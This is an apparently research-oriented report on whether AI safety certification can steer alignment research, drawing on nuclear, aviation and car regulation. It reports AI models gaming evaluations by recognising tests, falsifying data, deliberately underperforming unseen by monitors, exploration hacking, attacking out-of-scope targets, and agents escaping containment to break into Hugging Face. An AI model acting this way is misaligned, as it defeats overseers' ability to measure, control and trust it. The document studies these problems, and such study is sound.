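*Deployment simulation*, which OpenAI used for Astra's coding tasks, is the most promising way to make tests more predictive. OpenAI replays past conversations from real use with a new model in place of the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 that looked at types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predicting direction is a modest test, since guessing would be right about half the time, but the study properly checks a forecast against what happened, like comparing a reactor code with an experiment.

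The method is much weaker for rare failures. Neither model received a highest-severity flag in the 54,218 replayed coding tasks. By the rule used earlier for software testing, this gives 95% confidence that such flags occur in fewer than one in 18,000 tasks. If people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, there could still be about 55 such flags a day. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask a more capable model to do, which matters most when capabilities jump. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see the private conversations that the best evidence depends on.

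### Evaluation awareness

Reactor fuel heats up the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but some cars have behaved differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A language model can develop similar behavior without anyone intending it, through *evaluation awareness*, which is recognizing that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on this with OpenAI. They tried to reduce *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against deception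 before acting, then tested it in more than 180 environments that differed from its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the task might be a test of its alignment. When the researchers varied this reasoning, covert actions became less common if it treated the task as a test and more common if it didn't. The researchers could not rule out that some of the thirtyfold improvement came from the model recognising tests.

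Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 99%, they will measure 0.1%. The new version looks ten times safer but behaves the same in real use.

Models have become good at telling evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 89% of the time and the weakest 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

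These figures probably overstate what a model detects unprompted. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. The setting did not explain all of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed. Which model had written the transcript explained about 11% of it, mostly because of writing style.

Evidence from actual safety tests points the same way. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. At the level below, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Despite this lower rate, Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

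Bad results can be just as hard to interpret. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, so the model might not attack real targets. But according to OpenAI, in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking similar actions.

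Counting what a model writes about tests also misses some of its evaluation awareness. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words. In Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, Anthropic found significantly more written awareness than in earlier models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that researchers still have a chance to study the problem directly in current models.

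More realistic tests should help. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness only 9.6% of the time, though this was well above the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. After OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that evaluation awareness explains the whole improvement, although the filtering can't remove cases where neither model wrote that awareness down.

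Developers can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test to recognise, as researchers did when they measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road. OpenAI monitors Astra this way whenever it uses tools, but the monitors rely partly on Astra's written reasoning, which reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

### Seven weeks at the top

An airliner often flies for about 25 years, and manufacturers may keep building the same type for longer than that. Reactors were less uniform, which is one reason Downer doubts that their record can support as much confidence as the record of airliners. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, the median time a model led its capabilities index was about seven weeks, while an airliner's life is more than 180 times as long. This comparison is a little unfair because people keep using a model after another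 overtakes it, but developers and regulators still have to judge new models at a faster pace than any aviation authority has ever faced.

A model can be used heavily even if it is in service only briefly. At a million tasks a day, it would complete 49 million tasks in seven weeks, more than the number of flights the world's airlines made in 2025. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in those tasks, that would show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 16 million tasks. This is strong evidence about failures that somebody would notice at once, but weak evidence about slow or hidden ones, and it may not apply to the next model.

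Successive models do have a lot in common. Nearly all frontier language models use a version of the *transformer*, a neural network design from 2017, and developers train them in broadly similar ways. Researchers can therefore reuse many of their methods, though even methods do not always transfer. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could work little better than chance on another.

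Findings about behaviour transfer less well between models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI planted decoy targets in some very difficult cybersecurity tasks to see whether its models would attack them. Sol mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Anyone who had used Sol's record to predict Astra's behaviour would have greatly overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

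Other changes were for the worse. Astra can control its written reasoning much better than Sol, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain it. So a stable architecture is not enough, because training can change a property that matters for safety.

Fast turnover of models changes which research is worth funding. A detailed study of one model may be out of date by the time it is published, but researchers can rerun an automated method on the next model within days, much as Airbus could rerun its proofs after changing its code. Developers could also make smaller changes between releases, or freeze a version for high-stakes uses, as aviation's draft standard requires for neural networks.

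### What interpretability can support

Engineers understood the Comet crashes well enough to design later aircraft differently. Nobody can yet explain a neural network's errors that well, which is partly why aviation authorities keep such networks out of critical functions.

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal signals. One common tool is a *linear probe*, which uses a weighted sum of these signals to predict something, such as whether the model is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six models from four families. In every model, a probe at the best layer would, more than 70% of the time, score a test prompt as more test-like than a real one. So these models contain information that separates tests from real use, regardless of what they write about it.

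A probe alone cannot show that a model uses this information. It might only be detecting that test prompts are tidier than real ones. Better evidence comes from *steering*, in which researchers strengthen or weaken an internal signal while the model runs and watch what changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by steering signals related to evaluation awareness. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in certain tests, but weakening such a signal reportedly raised the misalignment rate to about 8%. That result is especially relevant to certification because steering recovered some information from a test that had stopped working.

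Interpretability can also distinguish between kinds of failure. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognized these actions as transgressive at the time. If that is right, teaching the model the rules more clearly may not help much, and researchers should ask why training left it willing to break them.

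These results support claims that a model has some piece of information, and sometimes that the information affects its behaviour, but not that the model has no dangerous tendency, because a probe detects only what researchers built it to detect. Steering may also disturb other parts of the model, so the rate in real use may differ from the 8%. Most importantly, researchers can't use these findings to calculate what a new model will do. A nuclear engineer can use equations for temperature, time and oxidation to estimate when cladding will become brittle. Researchers have no similar way to predict how often a given training method will produce deception.

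### What reactor licensing managed without

Reactor licensing began without several of these conditions. In 1971 the AEC had little evidence besides the Semiscale tests, reactors were quickly getting larger, and the research on used cladding was decades away. Predictive tests and a better understanding of failure came mostly from the research, so they can hardly have been necessary to start it. Design stability also seems helpful but not essential. Evidence costs less and stays valid longer when designs are stable, but regulators can do without stability if they are willing to pay for new evidence when designs change.

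A measurable criterion is closer to being necessary, at least if certification is to guide research as well as permit a product. The AEC's numbers could guide research without being perfect. Researchers could show that the 17% oxidation limit was inadequate partly because it was specific enough to test.

The AEC also had two advantages that AI developers lack. Its reactors did not react to being tested, and its engineers usually knew whether a higher or lower value was worse, which made the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K possible. More testing reduced their uncertainty. If a model recognises tests, more tests of the same kind may only repeat the same misleading result. For any safety case that relies on observed good behaviour, the condition that the system does not react to being tested therefore seems the most necessary of the five.

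AI developers can make the pessimistic assumption that a model would misbehave if it could, instruct it to try, and check whether monitors and access limits stop it. This evidence doesn't rely on the model having good intentions, but the model must make a serious attempt. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, so developers also need a way to tell whether a model is really trying.

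## Institutional conditions for certification to guide research, and where frontier AI stands

The AEC's limit on cladding temperature guided research partly because laboratories could measure that temperature, and partly because a plant owner that could not meet the limit risked losing a licence. Even a perfect alignment test would influence research much less if a developer could fail it and release the model anyway.

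The histories of reactors, aircraft and cars suggest four institutional conditions for certification to guide research: someone outside the company can refuse permission, independent experts have the money and access to judge the evidence, investigations of incidents lead to changes in the rules, and new methods have a route to certification credit. Like the technical conditions, these are inferred from a few industries.

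### Someone who can refuse permission

This condition holds only if a refusal binds the company and the company can find out what evidence would reverse it. Both are true for aircraft makers, because type certification is compulsory and its requirements are public.

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the arrangement is closer to American car regulation, with its recalls, than to reactor licensing.

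American state laws are weaker. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups these two laws with SB 315 in Illinois as transparency measures that Anthropic backed. None of the three appears to require developers to wait for state approval.

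Laws like these still affect what companies write down. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers loss of control over a model as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

The US has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 the government took two off the market through an export-control directive. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Republic World, *Anthropic Sends Tech Team to Washington to Repair Damage*). Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic disputed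 those concerns (Montti, 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*).

That refusal was binding, but Anthropic had no published criterion for how robust its safeguards had to be. A developer can hardly plan research to meet a standard it first learns about from an emergency order.

Voluntary commitments cover more ground, but companies can change them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. In London on 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles for responsible AI, with representatives of several AI companies present, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. A company could endorse one of these principles, that humans must always stay in control,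 without changing its practices.

Two decisions from 2026 show how much depends on the companies' own choices. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate; under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No American law would have prevented Anthropic's change or required OpenAI's delay.

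OpenAI has since described its internal controls in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI also writes a safety case before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. These controls can create demand for research inside OpenAI, but everyone who can refuse permission belongs to the company or to the foundation that controls it.

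### Independent expertise and money

A regulator or adviser needs to be able to tell good evidence from bad, and needs funding that the company under review cannot withdraw. The NRC's annual fees roughly meet these needs for reactors, while NHTSA had to borrow NASA's engineers to examine Toyota's software.

The largest public body of this kind for frontier AI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly an eighth of what the NRC spent on research in 1981, in today's money. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has received only about $10 million a year from Congress in its early years. Both rely on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models, and neither decides whether a model may go on sale, so no licensing decision depends on their research.

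The British institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. That is about twenty times the cost of MLEAP, EASA's project on methods for certifying neural networks. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, but the institute runs project selection. This is a reasonable way to accept a company's money, since who chooses the research questions seems to matter more than who pays.

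Companies do not publish comparable figures for their own safety research, but reports from late 2026 give some idea of its scale. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Assuming $500,000 a year for each person, 100 people would cost $50 million a year, five times the American centre's budget. OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Much of this work is ordinary computer security, so not all of it counts as alignment research.

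Access has improved faster than public funding. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have since mid-October had access to new Claude models similar to that of Anthropic's employees. This should let them see how Anthropic trains and monitors a model, which testers who receive only the finished model have to take largely on trust.

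Six people are still very few for a company that is moving more than a hundred of its own staff to safety work. Anthropic also granted the access voluntarily and could presumably end it. Embedded evaluators may become reluctant to publish a finding that would lose them their access, much as the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees left fewer outsiders to question MCAS. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

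### Incident investigations that change the rules

After an accident, an investigation should establish what happened, publish its findings, and lead to requirements for every company with the same problem. The inquiry into TWA 800 did this for fuel-tank inerting, although it took twelve years.

The best test of this condition for AI is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the company between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be contained. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

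On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

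These findings suggest fairly specific research questions. A test of one agent would not have shown what hundreds of agents do when they find a way to communicate. OpenAI had also relied on containment alone, which left it without an adequate second defence.

OpenAI changed its practice quickly. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools. It also has its strongest models try to escape containment, so that staff can find weaknesses first. But other AI developers who read OpenAI's report are not required to make these changes, whereas an FAA repair order binds every owner of the affected aircraft.

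Several governments require companies to report incidents, or plan to.

| Where | Deadline for a report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | Without undue delay; the code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |
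| Australia | "Rapidly" | Announced, not yet drafted |

These duties may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A company's lawyers could dispute both conditions. The EU's definition depends mainly on serious harm, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers three weeks after the attack. A company could therefore have good legal grounds for not reporting a near miss, even though near misses let investigators learn before serious harm occurs.

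Australia has gone furthest in turning an incident into rules. An OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website, and the government considered OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour. The government released the recommendations on 10 November and announced the same day that it would legislate security controls, independent evaluation and incident reporting for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. It also proposed a new regulator to enforce these duties.

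The government had not yet said which companies the law would cover or when it would start. Piper Alderman, a law firm, also notes that the announcement did not limit how the government could use information from incident reports. Without such limits, a company may expect its reports to become evidence against it, which gives it a reason to write as little as possible. American aviation handles this by having pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for people who report, so the eventual law may include something similar.

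### A route to credit for new methods

Researchers need somebody to decide, and tell them, whether a new method would count towards a requirement. The long wait for DO-333, the supplement on formal proof, shows what can happen without detailed guidance. Someone who invents a better test for deception can persuade individual AI companies to use it, but currently no authority can accept it for the whole industry.

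The leading companies have a plan that could fill this gap. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including deception. Companies would pay for it, but most of its board would be independent (TechCentral, *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*). At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

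OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

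The case for such a body is mostly practical. The companies employ many of the people who understand the tests, and a common standard would make it less of a disadvantage for any one company to be careful. An academic could submit a method once instead of negotiating with each developer. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. His concern about political control is reasonable after the Fable 5 order, but a body that the companies control would depend on them instead of the White House.

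The aviation industry's joint committee on machine learning has already taken about seven years, so the argument based on speed is weaker than it seems. AI companies could move faster, but they would have to agree on tests that might delay their own products.

The objection that this is self-regulation is strong because the companies modelled the new body on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, but without its federal oversight. FINRA is private and funded by industry, but it answers to a federal agency, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. According to Stan, the AI companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The new body's enforcement powers are unknown, and a company that disliked a result might be able to leave. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick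 Clegg have both criticised the idea that AI companies can police themselves.

Research could also suffer if three companies decide which methods earn credit. They may favour methods that make their existing evidence cheaper to produce, as Airbus did when it replaced unit tests with proof. They would be less likely to accept an expensive method, even one likely to find new problems. A board with a majority of independent members would help, provided it could approve a method over the companies' objections.

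Industry can still write useful standards. Aviation companies helped write DO-178C, but following it counts toward certification only because regulators accept it. If a government could similarly accept or refuse the new authority's standards, the objection would be much weaker.

### Two proposals from November

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate essays on how to limit the pace of AI development. They disagree mainly about who should have the power to refuse.

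*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and a link between capabilities and safety measures. Risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and the law would provide a way to block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

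In June, Amodei (2026) had already proposed the FAA as a model in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that a government agency should be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November proposal goes further by covering models before anyone outside the company uses them.

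The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. The difference probably reflects competition. The median model to top Epoch AI's index stayed there for about seven weeks, so a company that waited 60 days on its own could lose the lead before using its best model for research. A law that made every company wait would remove most of this disadvantage among the companies it covered, but not against developers in countries without such a law.

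Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Its shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. One day's share price is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, but it does not suggest that they objected.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would be liable for harm even if they complied with the new rules, so they would keep some incentive to look for dangers that the tests do not cover.

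OpenAI's essay, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, relies on standards that companies would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they move past each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability mainly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gives the *i*-th actual token a probability of *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is

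exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure.

Anyone with the text and the model can calculate perplexity, which makes it more useful as a threshold than a phrase like "uniquely enable". But companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects perplexity. Suppose two models assign a text the same overall probability, so that the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ is 3,000 for both. If one divides the text into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are *e*^2.5 (about 12.2) and *e*^2 (about 7.4). Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters instead, but they would also need a common text that no model had seen in training.

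OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who presented the idea on 22 November, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious weakness, since some of the worst surprises in 2026 came from models that could work on a problem for a very long time, and a model could improve greatly at that without predicting text much better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its internal code.

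A threshold also shows only when a developer needs more evidence, not what evidence would be enough. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criterion to be *monitorability*, or how reliably people or automatic monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This would give researchers a clear priority, but the essay does not set a pass mark. It accepts that applying the standards will require judgement, but it does not name anyone outside the companies to exercise that judgement or set a penalty for ignoring the standards.

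Amodei's proposal would do much more to meet the first two conditions, but its chances of being adopted are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. President Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up.

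*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, giving them majorities in both from January. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats.

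The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the most visible support from both parties, would require less. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Its July version would have stopped states from adding requirements in these areas, but one of its sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a version of the proposal that would override state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

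## The case for letting safety cases set alignment research priorities

AI developers do not need anyone's permission to release a model, so nobody can make them produce a safety case. Researchers can still write the safety case they would want a developer to have, find out where it fails and work on that. The argument for choosing research in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In nuclear power, aviation and cars, the demand for certification evidence directed research that made products safer.
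2. Frontier AI resembles those industries in the ways that made this possible.
3. A draft safety case shows which evidence of safety is missing.
4. So alignment researchers should work on the missing evidence.

The history supports a weaker version of the first premise. A demand for evidence can direct useful research, mostly when the research has to answer a specific question about a danger already recognised. The emergency cooling experiments were useful, but licensing also drew attention away from small leaks and operators' mistakes, and much of the research on software test coverage mainly made compliance cheaper. Little of this history involves safety cases, and the people who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case learned almost nothing from it.

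The second premise is mostly false at present, because frontier AI does not fully meet any of the technical conditions and meets few of the institutional ones. However, a regulator has to know how much evidence is enough, while a researcher choosing a project only has to know that some evidence is missing and would matter. A funder can also pay for the work without having the power to block a release. The argument therefore does not need the second premise, but without it the argument loses most of its historical support and depends on whether drafting a safety case helps researchers find good questions.

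### Writing the argument before the evidence exists

Britain's AI Security Institute has done the most to find out. Geoffrey Irving set out the institute's interest in safety cases in 2024, and Hilton and others developed a method called *safety case sketching* in a 2025 paper. Researchers imagine a particular AI system in a particular setting and write the argument a developer could make for its safety, using hypothetical results where real ones don't exist. They break each claim into smaller claims until they reach ones that an experiment or a proof could support. They also list *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine a step in the argument.

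The institute's researchers first helped to sketch two easier arguments, that a model is not capable of serious cyberattacks and that outside controls would stop a model that tried to do harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a harder one, that a system could do serious harm but won't. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

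The company trains the agent through *debate*. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be able to settle a dispute about one small step even if it can't check the whole answer. For example, a dispute about whether a large program works might depend on which version of a software library it uses, and a person can look that up.

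The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the company keeps training the system on debates about its work.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The last claim depends on how the agent's errors are spread across sessions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and sabotaging a paper takes ten harmful actions. If harmful actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million. But an agent that took ten harmful actions in every tenth session and none in the others would have the same error rate, and it would sabotage a tenth of its papers. The sketch assumes that every error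 does as much harm as it could, which is suitably pessimistic, but this assumption doesn't rule out such clustering.

### From the weakest claim to an experiment

The first claim is probably the weakest, since nobody yet has a dependable way to support it. The second claim needs reliable human judgements. The researchers expect getting these to be one of the hardest parts of the work, but trial debates could at least provide some evidence about them.

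Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score well, but it cannot strengthen an answer the model never produces. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the best strategy normally appears in half of all attempts, the chance that all eight miss it is 1 in 256. But if the model avoids that strategy, so that it appears once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that any of the eight uses it is less than 0.1%. And if all eight attempts get the same score, none is above average, so the scores provide no training signal.

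A model that does this on purpose, to influence what training turns it into, is *exploration hacking*. When the scores level off, a developer can't tell from them alone whether the system has mastered the game or is avoiding its best moves. The first claim therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the system is not giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call the lack of one "a major gap" in their sketch. They also admit that their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main danger at this step is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the box for evidence blank.

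So the research question is how a developer could show that a model is not holding back during training. The sketch suggests several places to start. Developers could freeze the system that defends answers and keep training the one that attacks them. If the defender's score hardly falls, the defender was probably already playing well. Developers could also use a trusted weaker model to estimate how much a stronger one should discover. Or they could deliberately build models that hold back and test which methods expose them.

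*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) took the last approach, training fairly small language models to underperform on chosen tasks and then trying to restore the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. In several cases this failed, although the models still did well on other tasks. But automatic monitors could detect the behaviour, and training the models to imitate good answers quickly restored the ability. Leading commercial models sometimes reasoned about holding back when given enough information about their training, but they mostly did not act on it.

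The researchers taught the models exploration hacking, so the experiments show that it is possible but not that it arises by itself. The models also wrote out their strategy, which made them easier to catch. Other researchers can now test detection methods on these models, as requested in the sketch. Success there would be far from a guarantee of safety, because a method that catches models built to hold back could miss one that learned to do so more subtly.

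### A proof and its correction

The second claim fails if a false argument can win the debate. The best-known example is an *obfuscated argument*, which contains an error that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. The defender might split the argument for a false conclusion into a hundred plausible steps. The critic knows something is wrong but can't say which step, and so doesn't win under the older rules.

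*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic gives each step a probability of being true, instead of having to find the bad step. To win, the defender must pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. A defender who can't find the bad step either can't do that reliably, so the critic wins on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic can achieve this with computing effort comparable to the defender's.

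The new rules also reject some true conclusions. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent steps are all true. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. Lowering each step's chance to 99% lowers the conclusion's to 37%. The method rejects any conclusion without a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion stays likely after small changes like this. Rejecting these conclusions is safe but not very useful. Nobody knows yet how many important questions in AI research have stable arguments.

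The July 2026 version of the paper discloses that an earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. A developer that had relied on the earlier proof would have had a faulty step in its safety case, however carefully it had tested its model.

### What the sketch contributed

Both questions were known before the sketch appeared in May 2025. Obfuscated arguments had turned up in debate experiments by 2020, and researchers were already writing about exploration hacking. Irving co-wrote both the sketch and the paper on the new debate rules, and the sketch describes those rules as forthcoming. Jang and colleagues cite the sketch as one of several reasons to study exploration hacking, so they might well have done the work without it.

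The sketch added an account of how the questions depend on each other. For example, an exploration guarantee is much less useful if the judges reward wrong answers, because a model that explores thoroughly would then get better at misleading them. That is a good reason to fund research on human judges alongside research on exploration. The sketch also became the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) followed less than three months later, so the institute then had both a list of questions and money to offer outside researchers.

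The third premise therefore holds in a limited form, because a sketch shows what is missing from one particular argument. Researchers who based a safety case on reading a model's internal signals would find different gaps, which might not include exploration hacking.

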